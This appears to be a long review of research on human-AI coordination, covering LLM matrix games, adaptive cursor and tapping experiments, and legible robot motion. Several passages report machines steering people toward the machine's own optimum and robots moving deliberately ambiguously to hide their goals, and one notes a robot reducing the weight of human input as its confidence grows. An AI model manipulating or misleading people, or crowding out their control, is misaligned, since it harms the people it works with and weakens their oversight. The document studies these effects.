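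The researchers then had 195 people play ten rounds with GPT-4, with or without this prompt. People matched significantly more often with the prompted version (p < .001) and earned about 0.7 points more per round. They were also more likely to believe they were playing with a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt slightly increased mutual cooperation but didn't significantly change people's scores. A first-order prediction can therefore help a human-AI pair, at least in a game with two options and a simple pattern. The benefit may not extend to faster tasks, since social chain-of-thought didn't help language models in Yang and colleagues' pedestrian-and-car game.

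Some models newer than GPT-4 coordinate better without special prompting. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), models played a repeated Battle of the Sexes with other AI agents. By the last rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched its partner's choices almost perfectly and GPT-4o did so moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. A high match rate doesn't show that the players shared the gains, because one of them may have given in every time. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) paired people with GPT-5.2, but they played the prisoner's dilemma, where the difficulty is the temptation to exploit the partner, not deciding whose preferred option to choose.

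### Who sets the terms

In Akata and colleagues' version of the game, if the person prefers ballet and the AI's reward favors football, ten rounds would go as follows.

| Arrangement | Person earns | AI earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person holds to ballet, AI follows** | 100 | 70 | 170 |
| **AI holds to football, person follows** | 70 | 100 | 170 |
| **Both take turns** | 85 | 85 | 170 |
| **Person takes turns, AI holds to football** | 35 | 50 | 85 |

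The first three arrangements coordinate equally well, so the match rate and total score alone don't distinguish them. Whether the AI always follows or always leads determines who chooses the option they coordinate on. The bottom row shows GPT-4's mistake of insisting on its preferred option with a partner who was willing to share, which lowered both players' scores.

Whether taking turns is the best way to share depends on the game's payoffs. In the Chicken game above, it would earn each player an average of 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they get if both always give way. In Crandall and colleagues' Block Game, where two players divide a set of blocks, an equal split within each round earns each player 18 points. If one player takes the best blocks, that player gets 40 and the other gets 10, so taking turns with the best blocks earns each an average of 25.

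Turn-taking also requires more of the person than following does, because both players have to know whose turn it is. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone with a related game, the Battle of the Exes, in which two players have to choose different options and one option pays more. People took turns much more often when they could see each other moving toward an option before committing than when they chose at the same moment. An AI could offer the person a turn without speaking by moving early and visibly toward the less valuable option.

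Whether the AI should hold out for its share depends on whose interests its reward represents. If its only purpose is to help the person it is playing with, a reward that favors football is a design error, and the AI should go to the ballet. If it is arranging meetings for its owner, always following would let every stubborn counterpart choose the time.

Leading also requires knowing the partner's payoffs, which Bully uses to calculate its move. A follower only has to observe what the person does. If an AI assumes that the person gets 7 from an evening at the football when they would rather stay at home, it will keep going to the football alone.

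## How fast and how strongly the machine should adapt

An AI playing a repeated matrix game adapts between rounds, but an exoskeleton or a robot arm adapts while the person is still moving, so its designers have to decide how quickly it reacts and how much of each mismatch it corrects. These choices can determine which equilibrium the person and the machine reach and who benefits from it.

### A game with a hidden partner

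*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023; later published in *Scientific Reports* as Chasnov et al., 2025) reports three online experiments with 20 people in each. Each person moved a cursor left or right to choose a number *h* between −1 and 1, trying to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar also depended on a second number, *m*, which a machine chose and the person couldn't see.

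The person's cost was

*c*<sub>H</sub> = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − ⅓*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125,

and the machine's was

*c*<sub>M</sub> = ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*.

This is a general-sum game, and its possible outcomes suit the two players differently.

| Outcome | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person's optimum** | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| **Nash equilibrium** | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.02 |
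| **Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| **Machine's optimum** | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

If *m* is fixed, the person's cost is lowest at *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15. If *h* is fixed, the machine's cost is lowest at *m* = *h*. Both conditions hold only at *h* = *m* = −0.2, so this is the Nash equilibrium. The person's cost there is 0.02 + 0.0093 − 0.0133 − 0.0267 + 0.0587 + 0.096 = 0.144, and the machine's cost is 0.02 + 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.02.

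### Why a fast machine makes the person the leader

In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly moved its number a fraction *α* of the way toward the person's:

*m*<sub>new</sub> = *m* − *α*(*m* − *h*).

Chasnov and colleagues tested seven values of *α* with every person, in 40-second trials. At *α* = 0, the machine stayed at −0.2. At *α* = 1, it matched the person at every step. If the machine updated 60 times a second, as often as the researchers recorded data, it closed half the gap in about four seconds at *α* = 0.003 and in about a tenth of a second at *α* = 0.1.

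When the machine stays at −0.2, the bar shows a cost of ½*h*² + 0.2*h* + 0.164, which is lowest at *h* = −0.2. When the machine matches the person, the bar shows 0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096, which is lowest at *h* = 0.2. In both cases the person only has to find where the bar is shortest. With the fast machine, this makes them a Stackelberg leader even if they don't know there is another player, because the bar already includes the machine's reaction.

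A slow machine draws the person away from this outcome. Suppose the pair starts at the Stackelberg point, where the person pays 0.08.

1. The person tries other positions and finds that −0.067 lowers their cost to 0.044, because the machine has barely moved.
2. The machine gradually catches up, and the cost rises to 0.108.
3. The person now does best at −0.156, which lowers the cost slightly, to 0.104.
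4. The machine catches up again, and the cost rises to 0.131.

This continues until both reach −0.2 and the person pays 0.144. Every move the person made was an improvement at the time.

People's choices followed this pattern. At the slowest rate, their actions differed significantly from the Stackelberg equilibrium but not from the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest rate, they differed significantly from the Nash equilibrium but not from the Stackelberg equilibrium. A player who always follows the slope of their cost with *m* held fixed can settle only at the Nash equilibrium, at any machine speed, so people evidently responded to what happened to the bar after they moved, which included the machine's reaction.

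### How the machine takes the lead back

If the machine always matches the person, the possible outcomes lie on the line *m* = *h*, and the person picks the point on it with their lowest cost. A different line would lead them to a different point. In the third experiment, the machine used lines of the form *m* = *Lh*, which all pass through its own optimum at (0, 0), and adjusted the slope *L*.

Along such a line, the person's cost is

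(½ − *L*/3 + 7*L*²/30)*h*² + ((10 − 22*L*)/75)*h* + 0.096.

The middle term disappears when *L* = 5/11, so the person's cost is lowest at *h* = 0, and moving the cursor either way makes the bar grow. The person reaches the machine's optimum while still minimizing their own cost.

The machine searched for this slope without knowing the person's cost function. It tried two slightly different slopes in consecutive trials, compared its costs, and shifted the slope toward the one with the lower cost. For example, lowering *L* from 1 to 0.8 moves the person's best choice from 0.2 to 0.13 and cuts the machine's cost from 0.02 to 0.009. After ten pairs of trials, people's actions had shifted significantly toward the machine's optimum. The machine's final cost was not significantly above zero, although its slope still differed from 5/11.

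Bully, the leader in the matrix games, repeated a single action. If the machine did the same here, its best constant number would be −0.08. The person's best response would be −0.16, and the machine's cost would fall only from 0.02 to 0.016. Committing to a way of reacting gives the machine much more influence, because it changes what the person gains or loses by moving.

The second experiment shows that a machine can also do worse because it models the person's reactions correctly. This machine shifted its number by a constant in every second trial and measured how far the person moved in response. It then chose the best slope for that reaction. In theory, a person facing a slope of 1 moves by −0.2 for each unit that the machine moves. The machine's best slope is then 1.17, but a person facing that slope reacts by −0.35, which makes the best slope 1.26. The process settles at a slope of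 about 1.35 and a reaction of about −0.54, where each side's expectation of the other is correct.

At that point, the person's loss is about 0.060 and the machine's is about 0.043, more than twice the machine's loss when it simply matches. The people in the experiment changed their reactions significantly in the predicted direction, though the shift in their actions was not significant. The machine modeled the person accurately at every stage, but it treated the person's way of reacting as fixed when it depended on the machine's own slope. The machine in the third experiment avoided this mistake because it judged each slope by the results after people had adapted to it.

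Chasnov and colleagues warn that machines with goals unlike people's may need limits on how they learn. The person's loss is higher at the machine's optimum (0.096) than with a machine that matches them (0.08), but lower than with a machine that stays at −0.2 (0.144). So in this game, a machine pursuing its own goal served people better than one that didn't adapt.

### When more information makes things worse

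Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, repeated the first experiment with four groups of 30 people, using games in which the person, the AI or both controlled two numbers. Play was again near the Nash equilibrium when the AI adapted slowly and near the Stackelberg equilibrium when it adapted quickly.

At a middle speed (*α* = 0.01), people ended up about halfway between the two equilibria. The AI's cost was lowest there because its optimum lay between them. A designer who tuned the speed only for the AI's benefit would therefore choose a middle speed, although people did better with a faster AI.

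Three of the groups saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. The fourth saw a small map around the cursor, with lighter dots where the cost was lower. People with the map ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for them, even though the map seems more helpful. The map showed the cost of each position if the AI stayed where it was, but a fast AI moved in response to the person, so those costs no longer applied.

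The comparison may be flawed because the researchers recorded 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the map. If the AI updated once per sample, the same *α* made it adapt more slowly with the map, which would by itself have pulled people toward the Nash equilibrium. The argument against the map still holds, since a display that leaves out the AI's reaction encourages people to treat the AI as fixed.

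### Finding what the person wants

A machine can use the same technique to serve the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025), the person and the machine share the cost ½*h*² + ½*m*², but the machine doesn't know the formula and can't see the cost. It observes only the person's actions. It keeps a guess (*ĥ*, *m̂*) at the best pair of numbers and improves it with two kinds of trial:

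- In one, the machine holds *m* at *m̂*. Wherever the person settles becomes the new *ĥ*.
- In the other, the machine moves with the person, so that *m* = *h* − *ĥ* + *m̂*. Wherever *m* settles becomes the new *m̂*.

Suppose the guess is *ĥ* = 0 and *m̂* = 0.6, while the true optimum is (0, 0). In the first trial, the person stays at 0, since nothing they do can change *m*. In the second, *m* = *h* + 0.6, and cost is lowest at *h* = −0.3, where *m* is 0.3. The person has moved away from their ideal position to bring the machine closer to its own. The new guess for *m* is 0.3, the next is 0.15, and after ten repetitions the error is below 0.001.

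The guess stops changing only when the person doesn't move in either trial. If the person can't lower the cost by changing *h* alone or by changing *h* and *m* together, a small change in *m* alone can't lower it either. For a smooth, bowl-shaped cost, this means the guess is right.

The machine's guesses approached the optimum in a study with 80 people and in three 20-person studies in which one or both players controlled two numbers. But this cost function is an easy case because it has no *hm* term. The best *h* is the same whatever the machine does, so each player only has to find their own best number. Isa, Ratliff and Burden mention successful pilot experiments with the earlier, harder cost functions but don't report the data. They also note a larger limitation, that the experimenters gave people the cost to minimize. A person wearing an exoskeleton may care about effort, comfort and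 balance at once, and nobody can check the machine's answer against a formula.

### Two partners correcting the same error

In these games, the machine helped the person by reacting quickly and completely. Tapping in time is different because both partners correct the same error before either sees the other's correction.

Suppose a computer plays a tone every 500 milliseconds, and a person tries to tap with each one. Their tap comes 40 milliseconds late. The person makes the next tap earlier by a fraction *p* of the error, and the computer makes the next tone later by a fraction *q*. Together they remove *p* + *q* of the error, so the next error is

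(1 − *p* − *q*) × the last error.

The table shows what happens after the 40-millisecond error if *p* is 0.6. A negative number means that the tap comes before the tone.

| Computer's correction, *q* | Next three errors (ms) |
|---|---|
| **0** | 16, 6.4, 2.6 |
| **0.4** | 0, 0, 0 |
| **1** | −24, 14.4, −8.6 |

At *q* = 1, the computer moves its tone to where the tap would fall if the person made no correction. But the person also moves 24 milliseconds earlier, so the tap lands 24 milliseconds early. If both correct fully, the error alternates between 40 and −40 milliseconds forever, like the two A/B players who kept switching at the same moment. The error shrinks toward zero only if *p* + *q* is between 0 and 2.

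Real taps also vary at random. If each tap adds a fresh random error with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the overall error has a standard deviation of 20/√(1 − *r*²), where *r* = 1 − *p* − *q*. For a person with *p* = 0.6, that is 21.8 milliseconds with an ordinary metronome, which doesn't adapt, and 20 with a computer that corrects 40 percent. With a computer that corrects everything, it is 25 milliseconds, so a fully adaptive computer is a worse partner than the metronome.

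The best value of *q* in this model is 1 − *p*, so the computer should correct only what the person leaves. It should correct the full error only when the person corrects none of it. In *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization*, Van der Steen and Keller (2013) report that people typically correct between 20 and 80 percent of an error, so the best *q* for a given person could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. They put the best correction at 30 to 50 percent for each partner.

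The computer has to be the one that corrects less. People could in principle solve the problem themselves by correcting less when the computer corrects more, but this kind of correction is largely automatic and doesn't require noticing the error. *Sensorimotor synchronization with adaptively timed sequences* (Repp and Keller, 2008) found that people seemed to keep correcting the same fraction of each error as long as the computer was cooperative, and changed their strategy only when it was uncooperative.

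So far, the computer has shifted single tones and kept its underlying tempo. It can also change the tempo itself, which van der Steen and Keller call period correction. If its beats are 500 milliseconds apart and it adds half of a 40-millisecond error to that interval, every later interval lasts 520 milliseconds until it makes another correction. This helps when the person wants to slow down. If they were only late once, the computer slows down anyway, and repeated changes can make the tempo drift.

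### Performance and ratings with an adaptive partner

Fairhurst, Janata and Keller (2013), in *Being and Feeling in Sync with an Adaptive Virtual Partner*, scanned the brains of sixteen people as they tapped with a virtual partner that corrected 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of each timing error. Compared with the partner that didn't adapt, people's timing was steadier at 25 and 50 percent and significantly less steady at 75 and 100 percent. This account of the results relies mainly on *The Groove Enhancement Machine (GEM)* by Fink, Alexander and Janata (2022), who later repeated the tapping part of the study.

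People's ratings worsened at a lower level of adaptation than their performance did. They rated the task about equally hard at 0 and 25 percent adaptation but harder from 50 percent upward, even though 50 percent still improved their timing. Fairhurst and colleagues also found more activity in brain areas associated with deliberate control when the partner was overly adaptive, which fits with people having to work harder to stay in time.

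In the replication by Fink and colleagues, fifteen people tapped without hearing their own taps. Compared with a non-adapting metronome, the standard deviation of their errors was 8.1 milliseconds lower at 25 percent correction and 6.6 milliseconds lower at 50 percent, but not significantly different at 75 or 100 percent. The replication therefore confirmed the benefit of moderate correction but not the harm from strong correction. Enjoyment, a combined score based on ratings such as liking and difficulty, was unchanged at 25 percent and significantly lower at 50 percent and above.

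The results changed when people could hear their own taps. In a second experiment with 26 people, timing improved by about 4 milliseconds at 25, 50 and 75 percent adaptation and returned to near the baseline at 100 percent. Enjoyment was higher at 25 and 75 percent than without adaptation. The simple model would predict the timing results if hearing their own taps led people to correct less, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

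Fink and colleagues also had groups of four tap with a metronome that corrected a fraction of the group's average error. Correcting 25 to 50 percent helped again, and when people could hear the taps, even corrections of 70 to 100 percent improved their timing. So no single setting is best, even for the same simple task.

### When full adaptation overshoots

In the cursor game, people got the better outcome when the machine matched them completely, but in the tapping task, a partner that corrected completely was hard to tap with. These results seem to conflict, but the order of events explains most of the difference.

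In the cursor game, the fast machine reacted within a fraction of a second, so the person saw the result before deciding where to move next. In tapping, both partners commit to their corrections before the next tap and tone occur. If the computer could correct first and the person could then respond to the remaining error, the error would be (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) times its original size, and with *q* = 1 it would disappear whatever the person did. When they correct at the same time, the multiplier is 1 − *p* − *q*, which is lower by *pq*, the fraction of the error that both of them corrected.

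Full adaptation is therefore safe if the person isn't adapting, or if the machine can finish adapting before the person next responds. If both respond to the same outdated information, the machine should estimate how much the person will correct and correct only the rest. A delay can therefore make full adaptation unsafe. A robot arm that matches a person's movement almost immediately can adapt fully, but with a half-second lag, the same arm may be correcting an error the person has already corrected.

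Speed could also matter in games with several conventions. If someone who habitually plays B in the A/B game tries A, an AI that copies their last move still plays B, so the attempt looks like a failure. An AI that could match the choice within the same round would reward it immediately. None of these studies tested a game like this. The cursor game had only one Nash equilibrium and a smooth cost, so people could find a better outcome through small movements, whereas someone playing B has to switch to A outright.

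Some evidence suggests that the theory applies to more physical tasks. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009), pairs of people played movement versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game, and mostly reached Nash equilibria. When one person played both roles, using both hands, they found cooperative solutions instead. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* reports an experiment in which a robot assisted 20 people's wrist movements while estimating their costs. In a representative participant, the estimates settled in about 20 seconds, fast enough to be useful during a session.

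People might not remain so easy to steer. Chasnov and colleagues point out that a person who began reasoning about the machine's policy could reduce its advantage, and that the machine could then reason one level further, and so on. They didn't observe this. The people in the cursor game had one number to minimize, and because they couldn't see the machine's action, they had little chance to start reasoning about its policy.

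## Behavior that people can read and predict

People in the cursor game could do well without knowing what the machine was doing, because the bar on the screen already included its reaction. Someone clearing a table beside a robot arm has no such display. If they can't tell which cup the arm is heading for, they have to wait or risk reaching for the same one. They could learn how the robot chooses, but that would mean modeling the robot. Legible motion is meant to make this unnecessary. The robot moves so that people can infer its goal by watching where it is going, as they would with another person.

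*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties of motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, illustrate the difference with handwriting. A friend would expect a diary to be in its owner's usual scrawl, but the scrawl may be hard to read.

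### Inferring a goal from a movement

The model behind both properties assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Psychologists call this expectation the principle of rational action. Even infants show surprise when an action makes no sense for its goal.

Let *C*[*ξ*] be the cost of a path *ξ*, such as its length. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost, and the predictability score of any path is exp(−*C*[*ξ*]).

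To infer a goal, the observer asks how efficient the movement so far would be as the start of a trip to each candidate. Suppose the robot has moved from *S* to *Q*, and let *V<sub>G</sub>*(*X*) be the lowest cost of getting from a point *X* to goal *G*. Then

*P*(*G* | path from *S* to *Q*) ∝ *P*(*G*) · exp(−*C*[*S*→*Q*] − *V<sub>G</sub>*(*Q*)) / exp(−*V<sub>G</sub>*(*S*)),

where *P*(*G*) is the probability the observer gave the goal beforehand. The fraction compares the cheapest trip that begins with the observed movement to the cheapest trip of all. A goal loses probability if the movement would be a detour on the way to it.

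The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal *G*\* over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ *P*(*G*\* | path up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The weight *f*(*t*) can be *T* − *t*, where *T* is the total duration. This gives more weight to early hints, since the person still has time to act on them.

Suppose the robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with one cup at (−1, 4) and another at (1, 4). Cost is path length, the observer considers both cups equally likely, and the robot is heading for the right-hand one. Both cups are equally far from the start, so only the remaining distances matter. Halfway along the straight path, at (0.5, 2), the right-hand cup is 2.06 away and the left-hand cup 2.5, so the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of

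1 / (1 + exp(−(2.5 − 2.06))) = 0.61.

If the hand swings out to (1, 2) instead, the distances are 2 and 2.83, and the probability is 0.70.

| Distance forward | Straight path | Path through (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 54% | 58% |
| **2** | 61% | 70% |
| **3** | 73% | 77% |
| **4 (at the cup)** | 88% | 88% |

The longer path measures 4.24, which is 2.7 percent more than the straight path's 4.12. At constant speed, it raises the legibility score from 0.58 to 0.61 and lowers the predictability score by 11 percent. Some loss of predictability is unavoidable, because the straight path is the shortest and therefore the most predictable.

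Exaggerating the path further makes the trade-off worse. A path through (3, 2) raises the halfway probability to 84 percent, but it is 56 percent longer and only a tenth as predictable. A real observer might conclude that the robot was going somewhere else. The formula can't represent this because it assumes the robot is heading for one of the two cups. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the path can be and call the permitted range a trust region.

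### What people can read from a robot's motion

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model online with 432 people, who watched videos of a dot, the robot HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two objects. Some stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Their scores, which combined speed and accuracy, averaged 6.75 with legible motion and 5.73 with predictable motion (p = .019), while random guessing would have scored 2.5. Others pictured the movement they expected, then watched the video and rated how well it matched. They rated the predictable motion as a closer match by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both effects were small, each explaining about 2 percent of the variation.

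The predictability model failed for HERB. People found the robot's exaggerated movement at least as close to what they expected as its direct one. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the bottle, each gave a different answer. One thought HERB would swing wide to avoid knocking over the other object, and another thought it would grasp the bottle from above. People know roughly what an efficient reach looks like for a human arm, but they don't share an idea of what it looks like for a robot.

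A second experiment, with usable answers from 297 people, tested the trust region. Legibility improved as the researchers allowed more exaggeration in the dot's movement, then leveled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. Compared with moderate exaggeration, extreme exaggeration made them less confident about the goal and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object.

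Watching a video is much easier than working with a robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a colored cup, and the person gathered the ingredients that went with that color. Each person worked with legible, predictable and functional motion. Functional motion only had to reach the cup without hitting anything, so it could twist about on the way.

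When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33 percent sooner with legible than with predictable motion (p = .01). They took longest with functional motion, though the researchers had chosen the least legible of several functional movements. When the cups were farther apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well.

Identifying the cup sooner didn't clearly shorten the job. Total time did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = .27), partly because some people who guessed early kept looking back at the robot to check. Still, 12 of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion.

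They also tended to rate it as the motion they would have expected, and some called it direct or efficient, though it was neither. But when 16 people in an online follow-up compared the movements without having to infer a goal, they chose the predictable one as closer to what they expected about 70 percent of the time. So the loss of predictability may matter less in practice than the formula implies, at least when the exaggeration helps people do their part of the task.

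### When the robot misjudges its audience

A robot can move legibly only if it can predict what people will infer from its movements. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) compared ten formulas for scoring legibility with the guesses of 640 people. The participants watched part of a robot arm's movement and guessed which of three objects it was reaching for. Most of the formulas correlated only moderately with how often people guessed right, and the clear exception needed human guesses to calculate its score.

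In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated movements from one of three angles. The angle affected their guesses, but most of the formulas don't account for where the observer stands. The original 2013 formula also wrongly rated the straight movement as more legible than the other.

It is even harder to predict which object a robot is reaching for on a crowded table. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch robots reach for one of five evenly spaced objects or one of twenty crowded together. People's guesses were significantly further from the right object when the objects were crowded (p < .0001). On the crowded table, a planner that steered the hand away from other objects did better than an established legible planner, but people were still unsure of the target after the first part of the movement.

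Some of this decline comes from having more objects to choose from. The experiment also compared two legible planners with each other, so it doesn't show whether either would beat direct motion in clutter. The formula gives some reason to doubt that they would. If three cups stand in a row and the robot wants the middle one, swinging to either side points to the wrong cup, so the direct path is already the most legible.

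### Choosing what to show

When a robot picks up objects from a table, the obvious thing to reveal is which object it will take. Someone walking toward a robot in a hallway needs to know which side it will pass on, while its destination is usually obvious and of little use to them. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested this with 45 people, who walked up and down a two-meter-wide hallway while a robot came the other way.

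The timing in the table is how long before their closest approach the person and the robot were reliably on course to pass at least 0.8 meters apart. People rated the robot's competence on a nine-point scale.

| What the robot's motion signaled | Seconds before closest approach | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0.28 | 5.05 |
| **Its destination** | 0.08 | 4.62 |
| **A passing side fixed at random** | 1.22 | 5.05 |
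| **The side the person seemed less likely to take** | 1.16 | 5.66 |
| **Whichever passing arrangement was emerging** | 1.63 | 5.75 |

Signaling the destination was no better than signaling nothing. The direct path down a hallway is the most predictable and shows the robot's destination most clearly, but it leaves the conflict unresolved. One participant complained that this robot "ignored my location."

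It is less certain that people did better with the other robots because they read the robots' behavior. A robot that moves aside early makes room even for someone who hasn't noticed it. The robots that signaled a side also did 18 to 23 percent of the avoiding, compared with 14 percent for the robot that signaled nothing. The researchers asked people whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going, and the answers did not differ significantly between versions.

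The robot that signaled a randomly chosen side comes closest to isolating the effect of the signal, because it ignored both the person's preference and the usual side for passing. People still changed speed less abruptly with it than with the robot that signaled nothing. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that legibility and consideration are hard to separate in the two versions that adapted to the person.

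Another 45 people then did the same task while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The robot that reinforced the emerging arrangement secured a comfortable distance 2.35 seconds ahead, compared with 0.81 seconds for the robot that signaled nothing. Unlike the earlier participants, however, the distracted people did not rate the robots significantly differently. They may have responded to the motion without thinking, or the robot may have got out of their way. The robot was also moving at only 0.33 meters per second, well below walking speed, so a distracted person had time to react.

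### Showing a belief about the person's goal

In shared autonomy, a robot helps a person steer its arm by inferring what they are reaching for and adding its own movement to theirs. The robot has no goal of its own to reveal, only its inference about the person's goal. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the person can't tell which one the robot has inferred. They may keep steering even when the robot is right, and notice too late when it is wrong.

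Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, had the robot show its belief, meaning the goal it considered most likely, through the way it moved. At each step, it chooses the action *a* that maximizes *λL*(*a*) + *Q*(*a*). *Q* is higher the closer the action brings the arm to the inferred goal *θ*\*, *λ* sets the importance of legibility, and

*L*(*a*) = log *π*(*a* | *θ*\*) − log max<sub>*θ*≠*θ*\*</sub> *π*(*a* | *θ*).

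Here *π*(*a* | *θ*) is the probability that a person who wanted goal *θ* would choose action *a*. An action that is equally likely under two goals scores 0. An action four times as likely from someone who wants a tissue as from someone who wants the cup beside it scores log 4, or about 1.4.

Liu and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with 20 people. Halfway through each trial, they paused the simulation and asked the participant which of two objects the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, people were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. With moderate and strong legibility, they were right 96 and 99 percent of the time. Strong legibility didn't improve people's ratings of the collaboration any more than moderate legibility did, and some people found the robot too assertive.

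In a test with a real robot arm and 15 people, legible assistance reduced joystick effort by 27 percent but made the task take 12 percent longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). That is probably a good trade for people with motor impairments, the system's intended users, though the experiment doesn't show how they would weigh effort against time.

This is a useful addition to one-sided adaptation because it lets people check what the AI infers about them without knowing how it does so. The important untested case is a robot that is confident but wrong. People should notice its mistake more easily, but the system gives the robot more control as its confidence grows and the goal gets nearer. The weight on the person's input can fall from 60 percent to 20 percent, which may make the mistake harder to correct. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

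### Does legibility replace a model of the AI?

Legible motion can replace a detailed model of the robot, but the person still needs a simple one. They have to assume the robot has a goal, know roughly which goals are possible, and expect it to take a sensible route. This takes little effort because people routinely do the same with each other.

It also tells them little beyond the current movement. One participant in the tea experiment noticed that the cups came in the same order each time, and identified the next one with almost no delay even when the motion was functional. That person had a model of the robot's plan and hardly needed its motion to be legible. Everyone else had to watch the arm again for the next ambiguous order. (A screen showing the robot's next moves could give people some of the same advance notice, though they would have to watch that as well.)

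Legibility shifts work from the person to the designer. An AI that only best-responds needs to predict what the person will do, whereas a legible robot also needs to predict what the person will conclude from watching it. Like the messages that S# sent to its partners, legible motion goes beyond pure one-sided adaptation. It assumes that the person expects efficiency and that the robot's definition of efficiency matches the person's, but with HERB the two definitions often differed.

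People can close part of this gap by getting used to a particular robot. Dragan and Srinivasa mention preliminary results in which familiarity helped, though much less when the motion was unnatural. But this requires the person to learn to model the robot, and a software update could make what they learned obsolete.

The regress of expectations that legibility also seems to bring back is harmless in the two-cup example. The robot plans around the person's inference, and the person may realize that it is exaggerating. But someone who expects the robot to swing right on its way to the right-hand cup will infer the same cup as someone who expects a straight path, and will do so even sooner.

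The regress matters more when the robot could gain by misleading people. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can make a simulated robot's movements anything from highly legible to deliberately ambiguous, and suggests that ambiguity could be useful against an adversary. Both kinds of movement rely on the same model of human inference. A robot usually has no reason to hide its goal in a common-payoff game, but it may in a general-sum game, and a person who relies on ordinary goal-reading has no defense if it does.

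### When the goal changes

The legibility score treats the robot's goal as fixed and gives the most weight to early signals. This makes it a poor fit for an adaptive robot, which is most likely to change its plan early on, when it has seen little of what the person is doing.

Suppose that the robot in the two-cup example discovers halfway that the person needs the right-hand cup, so it turns toward the left-hand one.

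| | Straight start, turning at (0.5, 2) | Exaggerated start, turning at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of the right-hand cup at the turn** | 61% | 70% |
| **Further distance before the left-hand cup looks more likely** | 0.83 | 1.41 |
| **Total path length** | 4.56 | 5.06 |

The exaggeration would have added 0.11 to the path if the goal had stayed the same. After the goal changes, it adds 0.50 and leaves the observer with the wrong belief for longer. Real people would probably notice the turn before the formula's probabilities reflect it, because in this example those probabilities depend only on where the hand is.

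A robot that may change its goal could therefore do better by not showing its goal at first. The robot arm that estimated people's adaptability did something like this when it moved straight ahead between the two bottles. The drawback is that the person waits longer to find out what the robot will do, which is the delay that legible motion is meant to remove.

The hallway experiment suggests that a robot can get around this by signaling something it can settle soon. People rated the robot as more competent when it adjusted its passing side to them than when it kept to a random one. But when it chose the side the person seemed less likely to take, it secured a comfortable distance no earlier than when it chose at random (1.16 versus 1.22 seconds). When it reinforced the arrangement that was already emerging, it secured that distance significantly earlier than in either of the other cases.

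One possible reason is that if the robot keeps choosing its side from the person's latest movement while the person is also responding to the robot, the two can keep stepping into each other's way. If the robot instead reinforces the arrangement that is starting to form, another switch is less likely. Goyal and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Even if it is right, a signal about which side to take settles only the current encounter, and the person still has to guess how the robot will behave in the next one.

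## Wrong expectations of an AI that adapts

People who work with the same AI more than once remember what it did and plan around it, whether or not its designers intended this. If the AI also adapts, what they have learned can go out of date.

1. In the first games, the agent and the person both fetch plates and get in each other's way. The person learns that the agent fetches plates, and the agent learns that the person does.
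2. Each now leaves the plates to the other. The soup is ready, and the person waits for a plate that doesn't come.
3. The person decides that the agent is no good with plates and takes over the job. The agent would now fetch them again, but the person never gives it the chance.

The person first relies on the agent for something it no longer does, and then works around a fault it no longer has.

Expectations can also be wrong when the AI hasn't changed. Some people misunderstand it from the start, and others know that it adapts but expect it to adapt more than it does. The cause matters because announcing an update won't correct a misunderstanding that someone already had before it.

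### When a better AI makes the team worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied what happens when a developer improves an AI that people already know. They hired online workers to sort objects as defective or not defective with help from an AI called Marvin. The workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, because the right answers were random. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or have the answer computed, which earned nothing.

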